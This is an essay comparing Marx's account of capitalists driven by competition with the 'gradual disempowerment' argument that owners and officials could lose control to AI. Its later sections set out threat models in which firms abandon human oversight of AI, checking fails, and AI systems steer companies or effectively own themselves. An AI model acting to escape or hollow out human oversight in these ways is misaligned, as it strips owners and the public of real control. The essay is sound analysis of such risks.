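# Capitalists as Personifications of Capital and the Claim That Elites Lose Control to AI

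## The two claims and the terms they use

Karl Marx (1818–1883), the German philosopher and critic of economics, held that capitalists do not direct capitalism. Competition forces each of them to keep expanding the business, whatever they personally want, because owners who stop expanding soon go out of business. In the 1867 preface to his main work, *Capital*, Marx wrote that he dealt with individuals only as "personifications of economic categories". In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued that competition could lead people to hand over so much work and judgement to artificial intelligence that humans lose control of economies and states. Company owners and heads of government would lose control too.

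Both conclusions are odd because they concern people who own the property, sign the orders and take a large share of the gains. The elites are large owners of capital, company executives and senior state officials. Marx thought the condition he described already existed, while Kulveit and colleagues describe one that might come. If either argument holds, factory owners and workers start to look like fellow sufferers, because both are subject to something neither controls. This is awkward because Marx spent most of his working life arguing that their interests clash.

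### Capital, wage labour, surplus value and class

Marx defined capital by how its owner uses it. A family that buys a van for camping holidays spends its money, while a courier business owner who buys the same van "advances" the money, in Marx's vocabulary, and expects to get more back. In *Capital Volume One*, Marx gives the example of a merchant who buys 2,000 pounds of cotton for £100 and resells it for £110. He writes the sequence as M–C–M′, money to commodity to more money, where M′ = M + ΔM and ΔM is the extra £10. A peasant who sells corn for £3 and buys clothes with it follows a different sequence, C–M–C, which ends once he has the clothes. The merchant's sequence has no such end, because it leaves him with only a larger sum of money, which earns nothing and ceases to be capital if he locks it in a chest. To keep it as capital, he has to advance it again. Accumulation is turning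 profit into additional capital instead of consuming it.

Marx called the extra £10 surplus value, and he did not think trade could explain it. If goods on average sell for what they are worth, one merchant's gain from a clever bargain is another's loss. The source has to be something a capitalist can buy at full price and still get more out of than he paid, and Marx thought this was human work.

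Wage labour is the sale of one's capacity to work, for a set time, by someone who has little else to sell. A barista paid for an eight-hour shift at a café is a wage labourer. In *Wage Labour and Capital*, Marx describes a weaver who gets two shillings for twelve hours at his employer's loom, while the employer sells the cloth for, say, 20 shillings. The weaver has no claim on the 20 shillings, but he keeps his two shillings even if nobody buys the cloth.

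A later chapter of *Capital Volume One* gives most of the arithmetic of the surplus. Suppose it takes six hours of society's labour to produce what a worker needs for a day (food, fuel, housing, and something for the children who will replace him), and that six hours of labour produce three shillings of value. An employer who pays three shillings a day has paid the full value of what he bought. But if the shift lasts twelve hours, the worker adds six shillings of value and the employer keeps three. The barista, likewise, might cover her own wage by lunchtime and work the afternoon for the owner. Marx's theory explains this surplus without assuming that anyone has cheated her. A serf could see which part of his work was unpaid labour for the lord, because he did it in a different place. Marx observes, in a passage included in *Marx on Wages*, that a money wage hides the same division.

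Most economists today reject the theory of value behind this arithmetic and attribute profit to other things, such as scarce capital, risk or market power. The dispute matters less for a claim about what drives capitalists, since M–C–M′ describes what an investor is trying to do wherever the ΔM comes from, but it matters a good deal for claims about full automation. Jacobin's *What Marx Can Tell Us About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) starts from Marx's formula for the rate of profit, s/(c+v), where c is the capital spent on machines and materials, v is the capital spent on wages and s is the surplus value. In an economy with 80 in machines and materials, 20 in wages and a surplus equal to the wages, the rate of profit is 20%. If the split shifts to 99 and 1 and the surplus still equals the wages, the rate drops to 1%. On this argument, an economy with almost no workers has almost no profit,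 and capitalists lose their reason to invest.

Anyone who takes Marx's value theory literally should therefore expect accumulation to stall at about the point where the worry about AI starts to apply. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is easier to compare with Marx's claim about competition, which can be true even if that theory is false.

Marx defines class by what people own and how they get their living. In an 1888 note to the *Manifesto of the Communist Party* (1848), his co-author Friedrich Engels defined the bourgeoisie as those who own the means of production and employ wage labour, and the proletariat as those who have no means of production and must sell their labour-power to live. The café owner and the barista belong to different classes even in a bad year when she takes home more than he does. Class conflict is the opposition between the two classes' interests. For example, he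 gains at her expense when she spends an unpaid half-hour closing up. The definition fits some people poorly. A chief executive may formally be an employee, and a minister may own nothing, so elites in the sense used above are not a class in Marx's sense.

### The gradual disempowerment claim

Kulveit and colleagues start by explaining why economies, states and cultures have served human wants as well as they have. Part of the answer is that people steer these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. The other part, which is easier to overlook, is that these systems could not run without human labour, thought and cooperation, so whoever wanted a productive firm or a strong state had to keep many people fed, trained and more or less willing. AI that does the same work better or more cheaply would remove that need, and people would lose the leverage it gave them. Their votes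 and purchases would count for less too, because money shapes politics and culture, and both in turn shape the economy. This can happen without anyone planning it, and without any AI system disobeying the company or ministry that runs it. Each decision to replace a person can make sense to whoever makes it, but together the replacements reduce human influence, and Kulveit and colleagues think this loss could become effectively irreversible.

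The same group published a conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, in July 2025. Its abstract contrasts this slow process with the abrupt AI takeovers that safety researchers discuss more often. It also refers throughout to "human preferences" without dividing humans into groups.

The original paper's reference list contains nothing by Marx. The nearest entry is a 2021 work by Leggett on corporate capitalism. The comparison is therefore between ideas and doesn't trace influence, and a word like "power" or "control" need not mean the same thing on both sides. Reaching the same conclusion separately is also not strong evidence that it is true, because either side could have taken the idea that competition punishes whoever holds back from economics or evolutionary biology, where it is common.

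The likeness can also mislead, because in the AI case decisions pass to AI systems, whereas Marx and Engels described a loss of control in which no one else gains it. In 1848 they compared bourgeois society to a sorcerer who can no longer control the powers he has called up, which sounds a lot like a warning about AI. But their evidence was the commercial crisis, in which goods pile up unsold and factories shut although nobody wants them to.

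### Four ways of not being in control

"Not in control" can describe several different situations, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence of another. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes three ways humanity as a whole could be disempowered. AI systems could hold illegitimate power over people (domination), people could lose the capacity to build flourishing lives (incapacitation), or humans could lose their influence over the shape of civilisation (disenfranchisement). These categories are too coarse for a question about elites. By Bales's definition, the whims of a single human dictator are enough to prevent disenfranchisement, so the term does not capture much of what might happen to the dictator's rivals or to everybody below the dictator. Four other conditions are more useful for owners and officials.

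A person may have few good options. Marx's weaver can leave any employer, but he cannot leave employers as a class without giving up his living. A mill owner whose rival has installed a cheaper machine also has few options, since he can either match the machine or go out of business. The weaver is still worse off, because he already depends on finding a job, while the owner may have to look for one only if his business fails.

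People who serve an end they did not choose may still have many choices about how to pursue it. An owner may decide freely what to make, where to sell it and whom to hire, so long as the business brings back more money than went out. Marx was describing this condition when he called the capitalist "capital personified and endowed with consciousness and a will". The capitalist may even be enthusiastic, because on his account the growth of capital becomes what the capitalist wants. The condition is therefore hard to test by asking capitalists how they feel, and a better test is what happens to an owner who tries to run the business for some other purpose. The condition is also not always harmful. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team will train and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit, and nobody would say that the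 coach has disempowered them.

A person has effective control if they can change the outcome, and only nominal control if they keep the formal right to decide but cannot change it. An example of nominal control is a minister who signs whatever an AI system recommends because no one in the department can follow the analysis any longer and refusing would bring the department to a halt. Kulveit and colleagues consider a state over which people hold sovereignty only in this nominal sense. The test is whether a different decision by the minister would have led to a different result. The mill owner has few good options, but he easily passes this test, at least inside the mill. If he refuses the new machine, the outcome is very different and mostly worse, chiefly for him and his workers.

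Replacement means that the person no longer holds the position at all. Kulveit and colleagues expect that decision-makers who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement will eventually be "displaced by those who do not". The phrase seems to describe a more compliant human taking over the position, which changes who belongs to the elite but not its size. If an AI system takes over instead, the elite as a group loses that position. A good argument for the first kind of replacement does not establish the second, which is more serious.

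A person can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. A founder whose board forces her out with a billion dollars has been replaced, but she still has more good options than almost anyone. A constitutional monarch has only nominal control but lives comfortably. If a company head says truthfully that rivals make it impossible to slow down, that is evidence that he has few good options, but not that he has lost effective control over what the company builds or who profits from it.

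### Three ways of erasing class conflict

Critics who say that a theory "erases class" can also mean different things. The bluntest meaning is that the theory denies that classes exist. *The Communist Manifesto* gives an example in its third part, the German "True Socialists" of the 1840s. They rewrote French literature about class struggle as philosophy and, according to Marx and Engels, ended up speaking for "Man in general, who belongs to no class". This is a hostile portrait by rivals, but it describes the position clearly.

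A theory can instead admit that owners and workers exist but leave their opposed interests out of the explanation. Marx mocked the free-trader's picture of the labour market, in which a buyer and a seller meet as legal equals, swap things of equal value and both come out ahead. That picture includes an employer and an employee, but it gives no role to the fact that the employee must sell their ability to work and owns nothing else to sell. No explanation mentions everything, but such an omission is a fault when the conflict helped cause the outcome, for instance if owners bring in a machine partly to break a strike and the theory attributes the decision to efficiency alone.

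Writers can also leave opposed interests out of the remedy. Marx and Engels conceded that the utopian socialists Saint-Simon, Fourier and Owen saw class antagonism, but objected that they still appealed to society at large, and preferably to the ruling class, as though anyone who understood the plan would have to support it. Whether that is a mistake depends on the case. Anyone proposing a plan that relies on people who would lose by it needs to explain why they would cooperate. But an appeal to everyone may be sensible if those people would lose even more without the plan.

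A theory can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. In his afterword to the second edition of *Capital*, Marx credited the economist David Ricardo with starting his investigations from the antagonism between wages, profits and rent, which makes class conflict part of the explanation. He then faulted Ricardo for treating that antagonism as a law of nature, which would mean it has no remedy.

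## The capitalist as personified capital and the force of competition

In the 1867 preface, Marx treated individuals as personifications of economic categories and as bearers (*Träger*) of particular class relations and interests. A bearer occupies an economic role and acts on the interests attached to it, regardless of how he feels about the people affected. Marx added that he, of all writers, could not hold an individual responsible for relations "whose creature he socially remains", even if that individual rose above them in his own mind.

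In chapter 4 of *Capital*, Marx says that the owner of money comes to act as the "conscious representative" of the sequence M–C–M′, taking the growth of the sum as his own aim. In chapter 24, Marx compares him with a miser. Both want wealth for its own sake, but the miser's passion is a personal quirk, while the capitalist's is the effect of a "social mechanism, of which he is but one of the wheels". Competition makes each owner feel the general requirements of capitalist production as "external coercive laws", and he has to keep enlarging his capital to keep it.

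### Three readings of "personified capital"

These passages can support claims of different strengths. On the most modest reading, the capitalist is a modelling device. An economist who wants to explain rents may assume a landlord who cares only about rent, while knowing that actual landlords also have favourite tenants and old grudges. The preface fits this reading. In it, Marx compares himself to a physicist who observes a process where it is most typical and least disturbed, and says that in economics abstraction must replace the microscope. Reddleman, in *Vampires, Foetuses and Ventriloquism*, an article on the metaphors in *Capital*, likewise calls the figure of the capitalist an analytical construct. Such a model cannot show that any real mill owner lacked a choice, because the modeller deliberately left out the owner's other motives.

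The Soviet economist Isaak Rubin thought Marx meant more by personification than an abstraction. His *Essays on Marx's Theory of Value* calls abstraction "far too inadequate" as a description of Marx's method, since David Ricardo and many others abstracted too. Rubin took personification to be something that happens to people who own things in a market economy. A feudal lord and his serf have a personal relation concerning land and cattle, whereas a mill owner and a spinner may be connected only because one owns a mill and the other doesn't. Whoever owns the mill can hire spinners, borrow money and rent land, and if he sells it, the buyer takes over the same dealings. The position that comes with ownership puts pressure on the owner's motives, because he has to pay wages, interest and rent, and his customers can go elsewhere.

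Rubin gives a historical example that makes the idea less mystical. While craft production was still the norm, a master craftsman might expand his workshop until he was living off the labour of the people he employed. He still thought of his income as his keep rather than as profit, and he did not think of his tools as capital. He was in the capitalist's position before he had the capitalist's outlook, which he and others acquired only as this way of doing business became common.

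A much stronger claim is that the capitalist has no will of his own. Marx writes in chapter 10 that "his soul is the soul of capital", and soon afterwards compares capital to a vampire. On Reddleman's reading, neither the vampire nor the capitalist chooses freely, because the vampire drinks blood by nature and competition makes the capitalist thirst for labour. In the afterword to the second edition, Marx also quoted at length a Russian reviewer who had written in 1872 that, on Marx's view, the laws of society not only operate independently of people's will but also determine it.

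Marx's own evidence counts against this claim. Much of chapter 10 consists of reports by the inspectors who enforced the Factory Acts, the British laws limiting working hours in textile mills. One report describes how "the fraudulent mill-owner" starts the machines a quarter of an hour early, stops them a quarter of an hour late and trims the meal breaks, gaining 5 hours and 40 minutes a week. Another inspector blamed illegal overwork in the slump of 1857–58 on unscrupulous men. A third passage describes the profit from breaking the law as a greater temptation than many owners could resist. These inspectors thought an owner could behave otherwise, and presumably some owners in the same trade, facing the same prices, did. In the preface, Marx also allows that a person may rise above his role "subjectively", which would make no sense if he had no mind of his own.

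Rubin's reading, on which the role puts pressure on the person but does not replace him, is therefore the most plausible of the three. But it has a weakness. Marx says in chapter 4 that the owner functions as a capitalist only in so far as getting ever more wealth is his sole motive. If that is a definition, a mill owner who gives his profits to a hospital has stopped being a capitalist, and nothing any owner does could be evidence against the claim that capitalists accumulate. To be testable, the claim must include a prediction about what happens to such an owner's mill, and competition is supposed to provide one.

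### How a cheaper method binds the other firms

Marx works through an example in chapter 12. An hour's labour adds sixpence of value, and there are twelve pence (12d) in a shilling (1s). In a twelve-hour day a worker makes 12 articles. Each contains sixpence of new value plus sixpence for materials and wear on tools, so it sells for 12d. The employer sells the day's output for 12s, pays 6s for materials and tools and 5s in wages, and keeps 1s.

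Now one employer finds a way to double output to 24 articles a day. The day's labour still adds 6s of value, but it is spread over twice as many articles, so each contains 3d of new value and is worth 9d. Everyone else's articles still take the old amount of labour, and the going price is still 12d. The innovator needs more customers to sell twice as many articles, so he charges 10d. This undercuts his rivals by 2d and is still 1d more than the article is worth by his own method. His daily sales come to 20s, his materials and tools to 12s and his wages to 5s, which leaves him 3s instead of the previous 1s.

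Marx says that the other employers must then adopt the new method, and that the extra profit disappears once they all have. He does not work out what happens to an employer who refuses, but we can calculate it from his figures. The first two rows below are Marx's own, and the other two follow from them.

| | Articles a day | Sales | Materials and tools | Wages | Left for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
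| Old method, price 12d | 12 | 12s | 6s | 5s | 1s |
| New method, price 10d | 24 | 20s | 12s | 5s | 3s |
| Old method, price 10d | 12 | 10s | 6s | 5s | loss of 1s |
| New method, price 9d | 24 | 18s | 12s | 5s | 1s |

An employer who keeps the old method and has to match the price of 10d loses a shilling a day for each worker. If everybody else adopts the new method and the price falls to 9d, he loses two shillings. The employers who changed had to reorganise their workshops, but their profit is back to a shilling a day for each worker, the same as before the new method was invented.

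Employers as a group can gain in one way. If the goods that become cheaper are ones workers live on, such as bread or shirts, wages can fall without workers consuming any less. In Marx's example, the wage falls from five shillings to three, and every employer's surplus rises from one shilling to three. But Marx notes that a manufacturer who cheapens shirts wants to undersell his competitors and need not be aiming at this general gain.

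The same pressure appears in ordinary costs. The old method costs 11d an article and the new one 8½d, and any economist would expect a firm with costs of 11d to struggle in a market where the price is 10d. In a footnote, Marx quotes a London pamphlet of 1720 whose author had already remarked that if his neighbour could sell cheap by using little labour, "I must contrive to sell as cheap as he."

The pressure an innovator puts on other owners depends partly on the number of firms, which the example leaves out. If a hundred equal firms each sell 12 articles a day, one firm's extra dozen raises the total from 1,200 to 1,212, and the other owners may not notice for months. If there are only two firms, the extra dozen equals everything the rival sells. In a crowded trade, the pressure on each owner starts weak and builds as more of them adopt the new method. An owner who is slow to react can survive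 for a while, and one with savings can survive longer.

He can also match the price without the new method, by lengthening the working day. If an article sells for 10d and uses 6d of materials and tools, it leaves 4d towards the wage of 5s, so he needs 15 articles a day to break even. At one article an hour, that means a fifteen-hour day for the same pay. Marx quotes a similar case from London, where about three-quarters of bakers reportedly sold bread below the full price. A baker who charged the full price told an official inquiry that these rivals got eighteen hours' work out of their men for twelve hours' wages. Competition limits the firm's costs, but it doesn't determine whether the owner meets that limit by buying a machine or by making people work longer for the same pay.

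The example explains why firms copy each other's methods. It also helps explain Marx's claim that an owner has to extend his capital in order to preserve it. The innovator now lays out 17s a day for each worker instead of 11s, and these figures leave out the cost of whatever machine doubled the output. Competitors need money to keep up, and the obvious source is last year's profit. In chapter 24 Marx imagines a master spinner with a capital of £10,000 and a surplus of £2,000 a year. If he reinvests the £2,000, it brings in another £400 a year, and reinvesting the £400 brings in £80. At that rate of return, a spinner who reinvests his whole surplus every year has almost £62,000 after ten years, while a neighbour who spends his still has £10,000. If new machines then cost £15,000, the neighbour must borrow or fall behind.

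### The pottery owners' petition

William Wood began work in a Staffordshire pottery at the age of seven years and ten months. He worked from six in the morning until about nine at night, carrying moulded ware to the drying room and bringing back the empty moulds. In June 1864 the minister H. A. Bruce told the Commons that the potteries employed 4,500 children between eight and twelve and another 6,500 between thirteen and eighteen, according to Hansard's *Bill 55 Second Reading*. The younger ones carried the clay into stoves that were often at 120 or 130 degrees Fahrenheit.

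Early in 1863, 26 firms with large potteries, among them Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, asked the government to intervene. The magazine Once a Week reported that they wanted an official inquiry as a step toward bringing their trade under the Factory Act. In the memorial that Marx quotes, the owners deplored the effects of the work on the children, but they thought no agreement among manufacturers could prevent those effects and concluded that the trade needed a law. Marx took this as proof that competition kept them from voluntarily limiting children's hours. His quotation omits the owners' reason, which, according to Bruce's summary of the memorial in Hansard, was that only some employers would have consented to an agreement.

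That reason fits Marx's argument well. A pottery that sent its children home early while others did not would have higher costs and could not recover them, because its customers could buy plates elsewhere. If most potteries agreed to limit hours, those outside the agreement could work long hours and undersell the rest, which would give the signatories a good reason to drop out. Each owner does better with long hours whatever the others do, even if all of them would prefer shorter hours for everybody. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A law solves the problem by removing each firm's option to ignore the limit while the others observe it.

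Employers may want a rule that they cannot make for themselves, as the case of Blackburn's cotton manufacturers illustrates. When the price of raw cotton rose, they agreed to run their mills for shorter hours during a fixed period, which ended in late November 1871. By Marx's account, the wealthier firms, which both spun and wove, used the reduced output to expand their own business at the expense of the small employers. The small employers then urged their own workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised money for the campaign.

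The pottery petition is weaker evidence than Marx suggests that competition kept the owners from acting on their better wishes. The 26 petitioners ran large firms, and large firms often gain from rules that small rivals find expensive. Marx himself says later in the book that the Factory Acts hastened the decline of small masters, because complying with them required more capital. The owners may still have been sincere, but the petition also served their financial interests.

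The long hours also had causes other than competition between owners. According to Hansard, Bruce told the Commons that the adult potters employed the boys and were generally less inclined than the masters to treat them humanely. Many potters idled at the start of the week and made up the time with very long days at the end, and the children had to keep pace. Manufacturers said they could not stop the practice without risking unrest and late orders. A great many workmen petitioned against the bill. So the owners wanted the state to bind their own workforce as well as their competitors, but Marx doesn't mention this in his footnote. He does discuss the irregular working habits elsewhere, though he attributes them mainly to the disorder of capitalist production.

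The effects of the law raise a harder problem. Parliament brought the potteries under the Act in 1864, and Marx reports that every "impossibility" the manufacturers had complained of vanished within sixteen months. They began to prepare liquid clay by pressure instead of evaporation and put in better drying stoves that used less fuel. The cost of earthenware did not rise, and exports in 1865 were worth £138,628 more than the average of the previous three years. But if shorter hours did not raise costs, a firm that had installed the new equipment in 1862 might have shortened its hours alone without loss. The owners felt compelled to keep long hours at least partly because they misunderstood their own business. One can reply that owners had little reason to look for better stoves while they could have a seven-year-old carry moulds for fifteen hours, and that firms find solutions faster when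 they all have to change at once. Both points help explain the delay, but neither shows that competition would have ruined a pottery that shortened its hours alone.

The episode still shows that owners had more power together than alone. A single pottery could not set the hours of the trade, but twenty-six of them wrote to the Home Secretary, and within about eighteen months a minister was quoting their memorial in Parliament. Such laws did not usually come from owners' petitions, and Marx attributes the limits on the working day to centuries of struggle between employers and workers. But an Act of Parliament did override the coercive laws of competition, so they were not laws of nature.

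### What the owner still decides

Marx limits his thesis in the same chapter where he states it most strongly. Each year the owner consumes part of the surplus and turns the rest into new capital. Marx says that the owner alone decides this division, and calls it "his deliberate act". The owner can make this choice and still be what Marx calls a wheel in the mechanism, if competition sets only a minimum that he must invest. If the master spinner with his £2,000 surplus has to invest £1,200 to keep up with the other mills, he can do as he likes with the remaining £800. His freedom grows if profits rise faster than the cost of keeping up, and in a bad year he may have none.

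Marx also thought that the owner's wishes changed as capitalism matured. His evidence comes from Dr Aikin's 1795 account of the Manchester trade. In the early eighteenth century, a manufacturer who served his guests a pint of foreign wine set his neighbours talking, and he spent sixpence on punch and a penny on tobacco for an evening at the public house. Nobody in business there kept his own carriage until 1758. By the last thirty years of the century, manufacturers were selling all over Europe and living expensively. Marx concludes that the later capitalist "ceases to be the mere incarnation of capital". This capitalist comes to regard saving as abstinence from pleasure, and feels a "Faustian conflict" between the passion for accumulation and the desire for enjoyment.

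The conflict is milder than the name suggests, because a growing business can pay for both accumulation and the owner's pleasures. Marx says that the owner's spending rises with his accumulation and that the one need not restrict the other. A manufacturer with a fine house also looks like a man who repays his debts, so some luxury helps him get credit. Marx sarcastically calls this a business necessity for the "unfortunate" capitalist. An outsider therefore cannot easily tell whether an owner who spends on luxury is escaping his role or playing it.

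Around 1820 the economist Thomas Malthus proposed to relieve capitalists of the conflict between accumulating and spending by having them accumulate while landlords, office-holders and clergymen spent. According to Marx, the capitalists, who had long been used to good living, objected loudly. People who wanted only to grow their capital would have had less reason to object, although the capitalists also disliked the high rents and taxes that the scheme required.

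### Where competition is weak

If competition holds owners to their role, they should have more freedom where there is less of it. On the figures from chapter 12, a sole producer who ignores the new method goes on selling 12 articles at 12d each and making a shilling a day, because no competitor brings the price down to 10d. He still has a reason to change, since with half the labour he could make the same 12 articles, save 2s 6d in wages and keep 3s 6d instead of a shilling. But an owner who cares more about other things can forgo the extra profit and still have a good income.

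English cotton manufacturers between 1770 and 1815 come close to a historical test of whether capitalists keep accumulating when competition is weak. The English then had a monopoly of machinery and of world markets, and by Marx's count the trade had only five years of depression or stagnation. From 1815 to 1863, when it faced foreign competitors, it had 28 such years out of 48. The manufacturers kept investing even while they were protected. Marx says that the high profits of a newly mechanised industry speed up accumulation and attract outside capital, so the prospect of gain seems to have supplied much of the pressure to accumulate that he elsewhere attributes to the fear of ruin. The test is imperfect, however, because the English held the monopoly as a group, and their mills still competed with one another.

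Modern research provides better evidence on whether weak competition lets badly run firms survive. For *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (2007), the economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen had interviewers question managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturing firms in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. They scored each firm on 18 practices, such as how it tracked performance and set targets. Firms with higher scores were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive. But every country had a long tail of very badly managed firms. Poor management was more common where competition was weak, and in family firms that had passed control to the eldest son.

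These findings support Marx's mechanism as a tendency. Competition seems to weed out firms that fall behind, but slowly and incompletely, even in rich market economies. The findings are correlations, so something else may produce both weak competition and bad management. They are also more about how well firms are run than about what their owners want. The eldest son may want profit as much as anyone but be bad at making it, and the owner of a well-managed firm may give the profits away.

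Founders who control their companies raise the question of purpose more directly. In 1916 Henry Ford, who held a majority of the shares in the highly profitable Ford Motor Company, announced that it would pay no more special dividends. He wanted to build a huge new plant, cut the price of his cars and employ more people. Two minority shareholders, the brothers John and Horace Dodge, sued. In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court ordered the company to pay out about $19 million but let the expansion go ahead. Ford then bought out the other shareholders, which removed the possibility of another shareholder suit.

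No rival carmaker forced Ford to do any of this. His co-owners and a court constrained him, and he could afford to remove that constraint. Yet he fought for the freedom to reinvest, as Marx would expect of personified capital, even if Ford's reasons were his own. A founder with a secure majority and large profits can probably run a company for some other purpose for a long time. Ford's case shows only that a founder with that freedom may not use it.

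Owners can also give up the role of capitalist. A spinner does so if he sells his mill for £10,000 and spends the money on himself. He can live comfortably, because that sum is more than 130 years of wages for the worker in chapter 12, who earns £75 a year at five shillings a day for 300 days. If the spinner lends the money at 3% instead, he receives £300 a year without running a factory. He still lives off capital, since Marx regards interest as a part of surplus value, but the daily pressure of competition falls on whoever borrowed the money.

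When an owner sells his mill, the new owner faces the same rivals and the same prices, and has to run it in much the same way. This is good evidence for Rubin's view that the pressure belongs to the position. But the first owner chose to sell, which counts against the idea that the person has no will. Only individuals can escape the pressure this way, because if all the mill owners in Lancashire tried to sell at once, they would find no buyers.

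It also depends on having something to sell. During the cotton famine of the early 1860s, when the American Civil War cut off supplies, many of the smaller mills were weaving sheds that former overseers and other people of modest means had set up in the boom after 1858. Speculators had supplied the yarn, machinery and buildings. According to Marx, these small manufacturers were a third of those in the trade but accounted for a much smaller share of its capital, and most of them failed. Unlike the master spinner, who could sell his mill and retire on the proceeds, an overseer whose borrowed looms had stopped would probably have to look for a job.

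## How owners and executives could lose control to AI

The mill owner in Marx's example bought a machine to do his workers' job and went on running the mill himself. With AI, the cheaper method that rivals adopt may be a way of running the mill. The economic part of *Gradual Disempowerment* comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems will come to make better and faster decisions than people about investments, supply chains and the use of resources.
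2. Companies that keep strict human oversight of those decisions will fall behind companies that give it up, perhaps so far behind that they cannot compete.
3. People who try to oversee AI labour closely will fail, because it will be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for them to follow.
4. Owners and executives will therefore keep their titles while AI systems steer the companies.

Kulveit and colleagues mostly assume that AI will make better decisions than people. They point out that a calculator did the arithmetic but a person still had to work out what needed calculating, while AI can increasingly do both, so it could replace managers as well as clerks. Their assumption is a forecast, and AI may never be better than an experienced executive at choosing a factory site, for example.

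They argue at more length that companies which hold back from using AI will lose out to competitors. A company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Companies that employ people must also comply with minimum wages and safety rules and pay payroll taxes, which have few equivalents for AI. Investors will prefer companies that can expand this cheaply. Once a company expects to automate a job, it has less reason to train anyone for it, so it soon has fewer people who could do it.

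These are good reasons to replace employees, but weaker reasons to give up supervision from the top. A company could automate its whole accounts department and still have a director approve every large payment. Whether it can keep doing so depends on how much the approval costs, and Kulveit and colleagues, unlike Marx in his example, give no figures. A builder could keep the director's approval indefinitely if waiting for it lost one contract in a thousand, but a trading firm that lost every deal by waiting could not.

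The premise also assumes that no law makes every company wait. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that worsens the danger but omit feedback that would slow it, so they show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The Staffordshire pottery owners asked for a law that would bind every company, and owners about to lose control of their companies would have more reason to do so and plenty of money to campaign with. Kulveit and colleagues list compulsory human oversight among their remedies, but they expect it to work only for a while, because companies will evade a costly rule and countries without one will grow faster.

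They offer one sentence and a reference to a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano to support the claim that close oversight will fail. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes in more detail how this could happen. When AI makes work cheap to produce, checking it becomes the scarce step. The supply of competent checkers hardly responds to demand, and it shrinks if AI takes the junior jobs in which people used to gain experience. The paper also gives reasons this might not happen. Companies could use AI to train people faster than an apprenticeship does. They also neglect oversight partly because someone else pays for the rare disasters, and human checkers would be better value if companies had to pay for their own.

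Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because people often steer things they don't understand in detail. An airline passenger doesn't know what the pilot is doing but still arrives in the city on the ticket. An owner who understood none of her company's decisions would be in a similar position as long as the AI running it did what she asked. She would lose effective control if it pursued something else and she could not tell or could not stop it. Kulveit and colleagues think people can lose control without any AI disobeying its owner. They also mention that some AI systems might "effectively own themselves", and so have no human owner.

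### Losing influence and losing a living

Kulveit and colleagues call the milder of two possible outcomes relative disempowerment. People stay well off, and may even get richer, through shares, state redistribution or a basic income, but AI systems control a growing part of the economy's resources and decisions. Growth figures look excellent, which makes the change easy to miss. Eventually, almost all economic activity might go into things like vast computing centres performing calculations for purposes no human cares about.

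In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Producers might stop making resource-intensive goods that only humans buy. Food could become unaffordable even if entertainment remained very cheap.

The milder outcome fits elites better. If AI companies bid up the price of land, a tenant may not be able to pay the rent, but the landlord becomes richer. Scarcity can impoverish a large owner of scarce resources only if the owner loses the property or the courts and police stop protecting it. So for large owners, the case for the severe outcome depends on a political argument about the state as well as on market competition.

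### The decline of the aristocracy

Owners might not mind losing control if they still received the profits. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge (2024) argued that they could not count on receiving them. He posted the essay on his website in May 2024, eight months before Kulveit and colleagues cited its argument.

Millidge's historical example is the aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small class of landowners held almost all the capital and controlled the government. Within one or two centuries they were minor players at best, even though their capital should have put them in the best position to profit from factories, canals and railways, which needed enormous investment. Millidge writes about aristocracies in general, some of which ended violently. Kulveit and colleagues use only England's landowners, a closer comparison because they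 declined without a revolution.

An imaginary landlord near Manchester in 1780 illustrates most of his reasons. She knows roughly what every field yields, so she can set rents that take nearly everything a tenant produces beyond what he needs to live. Then a man asks to rent four acres for a cotton mill. She has no idea what a mill earns, and if she asks too much, he will rent from her neighbour. She gets a little more than a farm would pay her, and he keeps the rest. He builds his second mill with profits from the first, so he doesn't need her money either. She could try to buy into the new industry, but she can't tell which mills will succeed, and the owners of some of the best don't want investors. Even if she gets a stake in one, its manager knows far more about the business than she does and makes the daily decisions.

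Millidge expects all of this to happen again with AI, and he thinks the trouble with managers would be worse, because AI systems running a company would be faster and better informed than its shareholders, and probably smarter. People might keep nominal ownership long after they had lost any practical power over what they owned.

Millidge adds that even small losses compound. If established owners lose only 1% of their share to newcomers in each round of growth, their share falls by half after 69 rounds. He thinks that established owners today probably capture less than half of new value. If they kept only half their share in each round, they would have about 3% of their original share after five rounds.

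The arithmetic assumes that nothing flows back to the old owners. If newcomers also lost 4% of their share to the old owners in every round, through taxes or fees for instance, the old owners' share would settle at 80% instead of shrinking towards nothing. Millidge himself expects some to flow back. He thinks human political power will outlast human economic power, and that welfare states will distribute part of the surplus.

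Readers of the LessWrong copy of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* disputed its history. One replied that the heirs of Europe's nobility are still very rich on average, so the example supports the opposite conclusion. There is some evidence for this in England. *The Oligarchs Charter*, in La Vie des idées, reports a 2019 analysis by Guy Shrubsole, which found that less than 1% of the population still owns over half the land, and that the aristocracy and gentry own about as much land as corporations, oligarchs and City bankers do.

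Another reader objected that this counts only the survivors. The French royal family and the Qing dynasty lost their estates. Eighteenth-century Europe had perhaps three or four million nobles, and hardly any of their descendants can be living on rents from land today. Both replies can be right. An English family that kept its land through the Industrial Revolution may be very comfortable, but it is relatively disempowered because it no longer chooses the government or decides which industries grow. Millidge concedes in a footnote that such families are probably no worse off than if industry had never arrived, since they have modern medicine and easy travel.

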